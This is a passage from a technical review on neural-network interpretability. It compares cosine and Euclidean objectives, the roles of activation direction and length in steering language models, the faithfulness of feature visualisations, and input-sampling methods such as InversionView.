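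Massive activations are a problem for the cosine as well as for squared distance. For example, an activation might have one entry of 1,000 and a thousand entries of 1 or −1 that hold the content. Two such activations with unrelated content have a cosine of about 0.999 and a squared distance of about 2,000. Missing the large entry by 5 per cent adds 2,500 to the squared distance, which is more than getting all the content wrong adds. That mistake hardly changes the cosine, but getting the content wrong hardly changes it either. Subtracting the average activation first should help, as with smaller constant parts, and so should leaving out the massive channels.

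### Changing length and direction separately

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only an activation's direction did about as well as those given the full activation, while those given only its length stayed near chance. However, length affected how fluently the models wrote under strong steering.

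In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) asked whether later layers depend on an activation's direction or its length. In eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, they moved every token's activation by a fixed Euclidean distance, either by rotating it in a random direction or by making it longer or shorter. Activations in these layers usually have a length of 15 to 25.

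| Distance moved | Rise in loss from changing length | Rise in loss from changing direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 |

At the smallest distance, rotating the activation did about 43 times as much damage as changing its length. But changing the length did more harm on a test of whether the model prefers "the dogs run" to "the dogs runs". At a distance of 5, it reduced accuracy from 89.5 per cent to 69.1, while rotation reduced it only to 87.9.

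Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes how deeply a word is nested in the sentence. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlation was only 0.142, so depth accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in length. Oddly, the model also performed almost as well as before on grammar judgements when its loss had risen by 3.757, which raised its perplexity from 61 to about 2,600. The rotated and rescaled activations had moved the same distance only at the moment of the change. By the last layer, the rotated ones had moved about three times as far.

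The pattern also depends on the model. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, at small distances, changing the length raised the loss about five times as much as changing the direction. Later layers in at least some transformers depend heavily on length, even though a linear classifier can extract little information from it. In Pythia-410M, a classifier identified a word's part of speech correctly 81.6 per cent of the time from direction alone and 29.7 per cent from length alone, where chance was 16.7 per cent.

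### Recurrent networks that store position as scale

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) provides the clearest counterexample to the idea that networks store everything as directions. In it, Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single vector as memory.

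The larger networks gave each position in the sequence its own set of directions, as the linear representation hypothesis would predict. The smallest ones, with 48 or 64 dimensions, used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and recorded its position by how much they scaled that direction. The first token got the largest scale, the second a smaller one, and so on.

In a simplified version, let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), with a scale of 1 for the first position and 0.1 for the second. The sequence AB is then (1, 0.1) and BA is (0.1, 1). To repeat AB, the network finds the strongest symbol, A, outputs it, and subtracts it. This leaves (0, 0.1), which gives B. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

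The explanation was tested by replacing one stored symbol with another at the scale for its position. In the networks with 64 dimensions, this produced the intended sequence 87 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the best intervention based on linear subspaces. With the learned scaling switched off, the figure was 21 per cent. The network therefore uses the scales to produce its output. Ordinary probes failed to decode the whole sequence at once.

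The coefficients encode position, not the vector's length. In the simplified version, AB and BA have the same length but point in different directions, so a cosine distinguishes them easily. It can't distinguish A, which is (1, 0), from AA, which is (1.1, 0), because they differ only in length.

Close matches are a greater problem. AB and AA have a cosine of 0.995, and the squared distance between them is only 2 per cent of AB's squared length. An inversion could therefore score very well on either measure and still get the second symbol wrong. These codes appeared only in small networks on an artificial task, and Csordás and colleagues don't know whether large networks use them. If image networks use similar codes, the last few per cent of matching error could matter a great deal.

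### What a cosine objective discards

A cosine objective that compares a whole layer at once discards only the layer's overall length and keeps the relative strength of every position. Computing a separate cosine at each of 256 positions discards 256 lengths, and with them the information about where the layer responded strongly. The resulting image could then show a faint background texture as prominently as the main object. Activation grids avoid this problem by varying the size of their cells.

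Whether the length matters depends on the purpose of the inversion. Someone studying a face recognition system may need it to know how clear the original face was, and someone studying a classifier's confidence needs it too. The length probably matters little for showing what a photograph contains, and discarding it at each position in a vision transformer may even help. Length doesn't explain why people can't recognize the classic inversions and the metamers, which already had nearly the right length.

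Longer activations tend to come from typical, easily labelled images, so the plain dot product, which rewards length, might push a search towards clearer pictures. This reward isn't enough by itself, because unrecognisable and adversarial images can also activate a network strongly, as *Block Selection Method* points out. With a good prior to exclude those images, comparing the dot product with the cosine on the same targets would show whether the extra length makes the results easier to recognise.

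## What steering shows about direction and strength

Vardhan and Teja moved activations in random directions to see how much damage this did. Steering moves them along a direction chosen to represent something, such as joy or truthfulness, to see whether the output changes to match. Most of this work is on language models, and it includes the closest test of whether angle alone produces the effect. The test is closer because a program that edits activations can change their direction and length separately, while an image search can only reach the combinations that pixels can produce.

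### Making and adding a steering vector

The most common steering vector is a difference of means. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) make one for joy. They have a model write 500 joyful texts, and they collect 500 others that either express the opposite or come from an empty prompt. They record the activations for each text at one layer, average them within each set, and subtract the second average from the first. This removes whatever the two sets share, such as ordinary grammar.

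A steering direction can also come from a sparse autoencoder, which adds a fixed vector to its reconstruction when one of its components is active. Using this vector as the direction requires no contrasting texts, but someone has to work out what the component stands for.

While the model runs, the program replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h' = h + αd

where d is the direction and α is the strength. It usually does this at every token. If d has length 1, then, as You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, point out, the new length is given by

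‖h'‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h·d) + α²

Suppose d is (1, 0) and α is 4:

| h | h' | Length before and after | Turn | Cosine with d before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | (4, 3) | 3 and 5 | 53° | 0 and 0.80 |
| (0, 12) | (4, 12) | 12 and 12.6 | 18° | 0 and 0.32 |
| (4, 3) | (8, 3) | 5 and 8.5 | 16° | 0.80 and 0.94 |
| (−4, 3) | (0, 3) | 5 and 3 | 53° | −0.80 and 0 |

The same α turns the short activation in the first row almost three times as far as the long one in the second. Addition usually lengthens an activation, but it can shorten one that points away from d, as in the last row. The effect of a given α therefore varies between tokens and, because activations grow longer with depth, between layers.

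Adding αd to the activation h is one step of gradient ascent on the dot product h·d, taken in activation space. Rotating h towards d raises the cosine and leaves the length of h unchanged. Comparing addition with rotation is therefore much like comparing the dot product and cosine objectives, but without searching for an image.

### How the effect depends on strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified language model in which a single linear layer turns each activation into token scores, and every token belongs to one concept. They prove that the probability of the target concept rises with the steering strength α along an S-shaped curve. The probability of most individual tokens rises, peaks and then falls, and tokens outside the target concept peak first. When α is near zero, the damage to the model's general predictions grows roughly in proportion to α².

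The output of a real transformer also provably stops depending on the prompt when the steering strength α is very large. Once the steering vector αd is much larger than everything else, the final normalisation keeps only its direction. When the target was joy and α was 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

Results from eleven models mostly matched this theory. A second language model judged whether each steered text showed the concept, and the share of texts that did generally followed the S-shaped curve. In the exceptions, punctuation sometimes became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

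*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a different curve for personas and character traits, using coefficients from 1 to 20. These coefficients aren't comparable with the 200 above, because a coefficient's effect depends on the lengths of the steering vector and the activations. Expression of the trait peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of traits, mostly related to style or formatting, benefited from stronger steering. Perhaps the two curves differ because incoherent text can still contain many joyful words but can hardly express a personality.

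The effect of steering strength also depends on the layer. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered two sizes of Gemma-2 towards 500 concepts. As they increased the strength at earlier layers, the concept became more prominent and then less so, whereas at later layers it mostly kept becoming more prominent. Stronger steering always made the model worse at following instructions, at both earlier and later layers.

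Results for truthfulness show how narrow the useful range can be. You and colleagues rotated activations in layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B towards a truthful direction, where α set the largest fraction of the angle that a rotation could cover. They then scored the model's free-form answers for truthfulness and informativeness:

| α | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Product of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
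| No steering | 37.9 | 95.8 | 36.2 |
| 0.4 | 48.8 | 96.5 | 47.1 |
| 0.5 | 59.2 | 91.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 | 54.0 |
| 0.7 | 86.1 | 42.8 | 36.9 |
| 1.0 | 96.9 | 11.7 | 11.4 |

As steering strength rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model goes from giving better answers to giving truthful ones that say very little. Its multiple-choice accuracy keeps rising up to 1.0, from 27 to 46 per cent, so a researcher who used only that test would choose far too strong a setting. These rotations preserve the length of the activations, so longer activations can't explain the empty answers.

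The total amount of steering also depends on how many tokens are steered. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers a randomly chosen share of tokens and finds that perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and repetition both rise with that share. The best strength per token tends to be higher when fewer tokens are steered. Steering towards an emotion requires a larger share of tokens than reducing toxicity does.

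### Reliability across inputs and concepts

Steering can work on average and still fail on many individual prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. Each question had two possible answers, only one of which showed the target behaviour. They varied α from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the model's preference for that answer rose with α. For several datasets, steering pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions, giving a negative slope.

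Some of this came from the format of the questions. A vector might work better when the target answer was labelled A than when it was labelled B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they made the vector. Steering hardly changed some behaviours. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77), so the difficulty seems to depend largely on the behaviour or the dataset.

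A difference of means can also point in a direction that fits none of the examples well. If two pairs of texts give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), which has a cosine of 0.95 with each. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which has the same direction but a cosine of only 0.32 with each. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that steering works more reliably when the differences agree closely in direction and the activations of the two sets of texts are clearly separated. The averages in an activation atlas could also fit their examples poorly.

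Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason why one steering vector works on some inputs and not others. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, they split the vector into a part along the concept's axis and a part at right angles to it. They argue that the second part can speed up or delay the concept's appearance, depending on where it points relative to the input's own activation. They found this pattern in two models across 100 concepts. If they are right, a concept's direction alone doesn't determine how steering will affect a given input.

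#### Detecting a concept and producing it

Wu and colleagues compared steering with simply asking for the concept in the prompt. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. They chose the best strength separately for each concept. They also measured how well most methods could detect the concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

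| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | not measured | 0.741 |
| Direction trained both to detect and to steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear classifier's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means and the linear classifier detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means scores more than twice as high at steering. This fits the distinction Garg and colleagues draw between the vector a feature adds to an activation and the vector that reads it out. For images, too, a direction that detects a concept well could be a poor target for a direction objective.

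The low score for sparse autoencoders is partly due to poor labels. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatic descriptions of the autoencoder's components, and these descriptions tend to cover single words and miss broader ideas. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the ranking and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform the simple baselines.

A vector that steers well may still not represent the concept it is named after. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, made vectors for 20 human values that a psychological theory arranges in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. In a base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the angles between difference-of-means vectors partly reproduced the circle, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Vectors optimised directly to change the model's output steered about as well, but their correlations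 with the circle were only 0.03 to 0.12, none statistically significant. A vector can therefore steer through a shortcut, much as a readable image can show something the network doesn't encode.

### Rotation compared with addition

Researchers who prefer rotation argue that the length of an activation carries little information about the concept, and that changing it disturbs the model. You et al. found that the activations for truthful and untruthful answers differed in length by less than 1 per cent at every layer. Their method turns an activation h part of the way towards a direction d along the shortest arc, then restores its original length. If h starts 80 degrees from d, covering half the angle leaves it 40 degrees away, whatever its length.

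They compared this with two kinds of addition on a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions:

| Model and method | Multiple choice correct (%) | Truthful × informative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 34.2 | 48.2 |
| Addition to the whole activation | 36.0 | 49.7 |
| Addition in selected attention heads | 37.7 | 40.3 |
| Rotation | 50.0 | 54.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, unsteered | 35.9 | 74.4 |
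| Addition to the whole activation | 40.2 | 68.0 |
| Addition in selected attention heads | 40.2 | 67.8 |
| Rotation | 48.7 | 77.8 |

Rotation clearly outperforms addition, but besides preserving length, it also uses a gate that neither kind of addition had. The gate rotates an activation only if it leans far enough towards the untruthful side, and rotates it more the further it leans. Without the gate, rotation still beat addition on the multiple-choice questions, but the quality of free-form answers fell sharply at high strengths.

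The earlier *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (Pham and Nguyen, 2024) reflects an undesirable activation across a learned boundary, then adjusts its angle by an amount that a small network predicts for that activation. Both steps preserve length. On the same kind of multiple-choice questions, the full method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 29.6 to 51.8 per cent, while addition reached 33.7 per cent and reflection alone reached only 30.1 per cent. Preserving length was therefore not enough, and nearly all of the gain came from choosing the right angle for each activation.

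#### Holding the angle fixed

Aparin and Gaintseva ran the most direct test. They steered the seven models from their classifier study with six rules that separate the effects of angle and length. For each model and dataset, every rule used the same direction d, at a layer three quarters of the way through the model. These are the most informative comparisons:

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
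|---|---|---|
| Plain addition, with and without restoring the original length | Length only | Very similar behaviour at all strengths |
| Addition and rotation that bring every token to the same cosine with d | Length only | Rotation has much higher perplexity at high strengths |
| Rotation, with and without making the result 1.2 times as long | Length only | The longer version has about 1.8 times lower perplexity at a cosine of 0.7 |
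| Addition with the length restored, and rotation of every token by a fixed angle | How far each token turns | Rotation has much higher perplexity at high strengths |

In the third comparison, the scores for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all lengths tested. The angle seems to determine how much of the concept appears, while the length affects whether the model can still write well.

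A small example shows why length might matter only when steering is strong. Take an activation of length 10 at right angles to d, written as (0, 10) with the component along d first. To reach a cosine of 0.7, addition moves it to (9.8, 10), while rotation moves it to (7, 7.1). Because rotation keeps the length at 10, it shrinks everything else in the activation by 29 per cent. Making the rotated activation 1.2 times as long gives (8.4, 8.6), which reverses about half of that loss. At a cosine of 0.3, rotation shrinks the rest by less than 5 per cent.

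Aparin and Gaintseva similarly suspect that strong steering at a fixed length leaves too little capacity for other information. But Llama and Qwen normalise a copy of the activation before each computation, so the next layer receives the same input whatever the activation's length. Shrinking the activation can presumably do harm only when later layers add their results to it, because what remains of the original then makes up a smaller share of the sum.

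This doesn't explain the first comparison, in which restoring the length after plain addition made almost no difference. How the turning is spread over tokens may matter more. In Llama and Qwen, the first token's activation vector has an unusual length, and the token attracts much of the other tokens' attention. If the vector is very long, a fixed α hardly turns it, but a rule that sets the angle turns it as far as any other token's, which might disrupt the whole text. That would also fit the last comparison in the table.

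The results on rotation therefore conflict less than they seem to. You et al. show that a selective rotation beats a fixed addition, while Aparin and Gaintseva show that addition can be more stable when both reach the same angle. Rotation also doesn't clearly produce more meaningful changes. In the study of human values, its shifts matched the theoretical circle slightly less well than those from plain addition (a correlation of 0.40 versus 0.46).

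### Steering vision models

Researchers have also steered image models, mostly with sparse autoencoders. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that only 10 to 15 per cent of neurons and autoencoder features could steer the model's output. Suppressing selected features still improved the model's performance on three tasks, including one with misleading text in the image, and worked best in the middle layers. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that such features can also steer the pictures a diffusion model generates.

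The method in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) comes closest to a caricature. It uses an autoencoder to break an image's activation into its active features, multiplies their strengths by a factor γ, and turns the result back into an activation. It then subtracts the reconstruction made without the multiplication to get a steering vector specific to that image. If fur has strength 3, ears have strength 1 and γ is 1.5, the vector contains fur at 1.5 and ears at 0.5. Adding it to the activation exaggerates the features already detected and keeps their proportions the same. If the autoencoder reconstructed activations perfectly, this would only lengthen the activation as measured from the autoencoder's centre, so the method changes strength more than content.

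The controlled comparisons of angle and length seem to come only from language models, so this evidence doesn't settle whether angle alone is enough in image networks.

### How steering differs from inversion

Steering is more like making a caricature than like inverting features from noise. It starts with a natural activation and exaggerates one direction. The rest of that activation keeps the output coherent, as the photograph does for a caricature. Both methods break down when the exaggeration is too strong relative to the starting point.

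However, inversion uses the layers below the activation to find images that could have produced it, while steering depends on how the layers above respond to it. A direction can have exactly the intended effect on later layers even if the search for a matching image finds only noise, as the metamers already show.

For the same reason, steering gives only limited support to direction objectives. It suggests that an image search can ignore length without losing much of the content, but not that ignoring length will make that content easier to see, since close Euclidean matches already get the angle nearly right.

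A steered activation may also have no input that could produce it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove this for language models by extending the work of Nikolaou and colleagues on recovering prompts. Only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. A prompt could produce the steered activation only if the steering vector moved one of these points exactly onto another. Mishra and colleagues show that this has probability zero for both difference-of-means and random vectors. Someone could design a vector to force a match at one token, but the activations would almost certainly differ at the next.

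In three small models, a method for recovering prompts from activations worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on activations steered towards a persona. The nearest real tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, and the model answered that prompt as it would without steering.

Images are different because pixels can vary almost continuously, and Engstrom and colleagues found that faint changes to them can move a standard network's activation a long way. An image search might therefore get close to a steered activation that no natural image would produce, and the result would probably look like noise. The theorem rules out only exact matches, so it doesn't address this case, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a natural prompt could come.

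## Whether readable images support the linear representation hypothesis

Readable images suggest a less direct argument for the linear representation hypothesis than steering does: if a search that rewards alignment with a direction keeps producing recognisable dogs and arches, the network presumably stores dogs and arches as directions. The argument needs five premises:

1. Maximising the dot product with a direction gives an image that people can read. (True with a good prior and a suitable network, often false otherwise.)
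2. What people see in the image is what makes the network respond along that direction to ordinary photographs. (Weak, because an image can be readable without being faithful.)
3. The direction stands for the same thing at ordinary strengths as at the extreme strength the search reaches. (Weak, because the image shows only the extreme.)
4. Random directions would not give equally readable images. (Weak, because there is little evidence either way.)
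5. Each concept takes up a single direction. (False for some concepts in language models.)

Readable images also count as evidence only if they would be less likely in a network that stored concepts some other way. Suppose 90 per cent of directions gave readable images in a network that fits the hypothesis, and 80 per cent did in one that doesn't. A readable image would raise the odds of the hypothesis by a factor of only 1.125. The real figures are unknown, but readability depends on things unrelated to the hypothesis. Fort and Whitaker got readable images instead of noise by changing the prior, which can't have affected how the network stores concepts.

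### Readable images that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations are readable but wrong. They started with two units in the last layer of InceptionV1, one that responds to feathers and one that responds to, for example, donuts. They then added a small classifier that tells photographs from the images that arise during a visualisation search. The task is easy because the search starts from noise, and the classifier was right 99.5 per cent of the time. The classifier blocks the donut signal for photographs and the feather signal for synthetic images, and a new unit passes on whichever signal remains. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation gives a picture of a donut.

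Geirhos and colleagues repeated this circuit for every class, which let them shuffle the pictures for the whole layer or replace one with the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

Their other method needs no classifier. It works because synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. In one layer of a ResNet50, they added a component that stays at zero for photographs and takes over at higher activations. All 512 channels in the layer then gave nearly the same picture, and accuracy didn't change.

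Few people would do this to their own network, but it proves that a unit's picture can have nothing to do with its response to photographs. To see whether something similar happens in ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues made a synthetic image for each class in an unmodified InceptionV1 and compared each layer's activations for that image with its activations for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the typical similarity between photographs of the same class.

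The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In most layers, a synthetic image of a cat is about as different from a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza is. Using cosine similarity instead of rank correlation gave the same result.

Some difference is reasonable, because two photographs of cats may share sofas and carpets, which a faithful picture of a cat unit should leave out. The low similarity in the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects, is harder to explain. The test covered only class units in one network, but a researcher could also apply it to inversions by comparing the synthesised image with the original photograph at the layers below the target.

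#### What a maximum guarantees

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what someone can infer about a unit from the images that activate it most and least, together with its activation for each. They proved that, for a general neural network, this information can't guarantee a good prediction of the unit's activation for any other image, or even a correct prediction of whether it will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same is true of much simpler functions, including weighted sums of two or more inputs.

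A weighted sum shows why. Take an image with two pixels, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two possible units:

- unit 1 = 0.9a + 0.1b
- unit 2 = 0.1a + 0.9b

Two linear units can have identical visualisations but different directions in pixel space. In a two-pixel image where black is 0 and white is 1, a unit with weights (0.9, 0.1) and a unit with weights (0.1, 0.9) both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. An image with only the first pixel white gives 0.9 for the first unit and 0.1 for the second. So even when a unit is linear, its direction can't be identified from the image that maximises it.

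These are worst-case results, and visualisations of real units may be more reliable. Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualisations useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it, and they recommend combining them with real photographs.

### What people learn from synthetic images

If a synthetic image is faithful, it should help people predict how a unit will respond to photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the channel strongly.

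With synthetic images made by Olah and colleagues' method, participants were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With photographs as the examples, they were right 92 per cent of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. Only ten people took part, but a second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap, with 72 per cent correct for synthetic images and 91 per cent for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Results were slightly better for channels hand-picked for their clear pictures than for random ones, but the difference was not significant.

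So the synthetic images do contain real information about the channels, just less than photographs do. Defenders of synthetic images have several possible replies.

One objection is that the comparison is unfair because the participants had to judge photographs, which naturally resemble other photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that the main purpose of such methods is to explain how a network handles natural images. Supporters also often say that synthetic images have an advantage because they don't have to look natural, which supposedly lets them isolate what a unit responds to.

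*Feature Visualization* argues that optimising synthetic images separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany them. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include the rest of the face, so they can't show whether a unit needs the eyes or what surrounds them.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test this claim. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Each condition had 50 participants.

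Without example images, participants were right 60 per cent of the time. Synthetic examples raised this to 67 per cent, but photographs and the other alternatives gave 66 to 67 per cent. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, would have scored 63 per cent. So the synthetic images had no clear advantage, even on a task about causes. However, covering part of an image with a square of fixed size is a crude way to remove a cause, and a more precise intervention might give a different result.

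Another reply is that the images in these studies were not good enough. In their study of MACO, Fel and colleagues closely followed the covered-patch task and found that better images helped. Their four conditions were two versions of MACO, the older Fourier method and no images, so the study doesn't show whether MACO's images are more useful than photographs.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), the largest study, compared nine networks and collected over 130,000 responses. It found that photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network. Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet50 were significantly more helpful than those from a standard one, which fits the better inversions that robust networks give. But photographs remained far more helpful even for the robust network.

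All of these studies tested single channels, because the researchers needed many comparable targets. Directions taken from a photograph or a sparse autoencoder might give more faithful images, or less faithful ones.

### The extreme and the ordinary

In most of the 2023 study, participants had to tell apart the photographs that activated a unit most and least in ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a slightly harder version for two networks, with photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation. The example images stayed the same. Participants who saw synthetic examples scored close to chance, and those who saw photographs did much worse than before.

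The activations had a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no sign of a separate group of extreme images. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that a unit responds to one thing at very high activations and to something else at lower ones. People who had seen the extreme images seemed to know little about the rest.

A single best image can also show only part of what a unit detects. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose best image contains eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur, and even a spoon with a similar colour and texture activated it.

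Caricatures and activation grids take their targets from photographs, in which the layer responds at ordinary strength, but the dot product objective rewards images that produce extreme responses. If the linear representation hypothesis is true, a feature means the same thing at every strength, so these images can show what the ordinary responses represent. An argument for the hypothesis that relied on this inference would be circular.

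### Random directions as a control

A readable image is no sign that its direction is special if random directions also give readable images. According to *Feature Visualization*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random directions seemed just as meaningful as neurons, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found that neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. The article also reports experience consistent with both findings, in which random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons.

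This is thin evidence, because the article gives no rates and the random directions it shows were hand-picked. It also lists the 2013 paper among those that visualise with photographs from a dataset, so the early claim apparently did not concern synthetic images. Photographs are readable by definition, so the only question is whether those with the highest dot product along some direction have anything in common.

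Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, measured this more systematically. They used cosine similarity to cluster activations from an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, and each cluster gave them a direction. They scored each direction by how similar its five most activating dataset images looked, using an automatic measure that agreed moderately well with human judgements in early layers.

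The cluster directions scored higher than single neurons. This supports the idea that meaningful directions need not line up with neurons, but it doesn't test random directions, because clustering looks for groups of similar activations. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between clusters and neurons in untrained networks, so some of the advantage must come from the pictures and the architecture rather than from learned concepts.

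Another of their experiments is closer to a random control. They added the activations of every pair of neurons in a layer and scored each sum. Most sums scored lower than the better neuron of the pair, so combining neurons arbitrarily usually produces a less coherent direction, although a fair number of sums scored higher.

Klindt and colleagues used dataset images instead of synthetic ones because earlier studies had found synthetic images less interpretable. The two kinds of image can also give different rankings, since the activation atlas researchers judged synthetic images made from cluster centres to be worse than those made from grid averages.

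#### Why a random direction might give a readable image

Even if most random directions gave readable images, the hypothesis could still be true. Suppose a layer of 512 channels stores 10,000 features in superposition. A random direction has a cosine of only about ±0.04 with a typical feature, but the best-aligned of the 10,000 will probably reach about 0.17. An image can show only a limited number of features strongly at once, so maximizing the dot product may favor the few that align best. The result could be a clear picture of a wheel, for example, even though the direction is only weakly aligned with the wheel feature.

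Readable images from random directions would therefore undermine the argument that readability supports the linear representation hypothesis, but they would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis itself. They would also show that a clear image can describe its direction poorly.

A proper control would use synthetic images for neurons, learned directions and random directions, all made with the same prior. Viewers who didn't know which was which would describe the images and predict the response to new photographs. Some of the random directions should have the same covariance as real activations, as in Lee and Heimersheim's tests on GPT-2. None of the studies above ran such a control.

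### Features with more than one dimension

The readability argument also assumes that each concept has one direction, but the circular code for days of the week is two-dimensional. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) cites *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels and colleagues, as part of the active debate over linearity.

To see what a single-direction objective would show of such a code, put Monday at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and each later day about 51 degrees further round. The dot products with Monday's vector are:

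| Day | Dot product with Monday |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

A search along Monday's direction would find Monday, and searches along the other six directions would find the other six days. A researcher could easily conclude that the model has seven separate features, because the results would not show that the days form a cycle.

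Averages are more misleading. The average of Monday and Thursday points midway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so a search towards it would return one of those two days, even though neither went into the average. Euclidean matching and the cosine would do the same, because all seven vectors have the same length.

A vision network could similarly store the orientation of an edge as a position on a circle. Searching at many angles within a plane, as Hamblin and colleagues did for pairs of neurons, would reveal the circle, but only if researchers already knew which plane to search.

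Circular codes, such as those for days of the week, are evidence against the claim that each concept has its own direction, but not necessarily against linearity in Olah's sense. A feature can occupy a plane and still add to other features, with its angle representing the day and its length representing how strongly the feature is present.

### Sampling many inputs

Instead of one extreme image, a researcher can look at many ordinary inputs that produce nearly the same activation. Whatever they share is probably what the activation encodes, and whatever varies is what the network has discarded at that point. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, do this for language models:

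1. Run many inputs through the model and record the activations.
2. Train a second language model, the decoder, to write the input that produced a given activation.
3. Give the decoder a target activation and have it write many inputs, with some added randomness for variety.
4. Run each of these through the original model, and keep those whose activations fall within a set distance of the target.
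5. Look for what the remaining inputs have in common.

The fourth step keeps an input only if the original model responds to it in nearly the same way, which filters out artifacts the decoder introduced.

One test model counts how often a letter occurs in a string. Partway through the first layer, strings with three and four copies of "g" had similar activations. By the end of the layer, only strings with exactly three copies had activations close to that of a target string with three. In the next layer, changing the letter had little effect on the activation as long as the count stayed the same. A single synthesised input could not have shown that the letter can vary, because it would have contained one particular letter.

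Sampling can also reveal features that vary by degrees. In a model that adds three-digit numbers, one part of the network gave similar activations for inputs whose tens digits were equal or close. If a model represents the days of the week on a circle, widening the accepted distance from Monday's activation would bring in Tuesday and Sunday next, which would hint at the cycle.

#### The choice of distance

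For counting and addition, Huang and colleagues use Euclidean distance divided by the length of the target, ‖h − v‖/‖v‖, and accept distances up to 0.1. For a GPT-2 task of working out which of two people receives a gift, they use cosine distance, 1 − cos(h, v), with the same limit.

They also tried Euclidean distance on the GPT-2 task. A limit of 0.1 often left few inputs or none, but a limit of 0.4 led to the same interpretations as the cosine. For example, for a part of the network that tracks the order of the names, the person giving the gift came first in every sampled sentence up to a distance of 0.33, as in the original, and second in those from 0.48 upwards.

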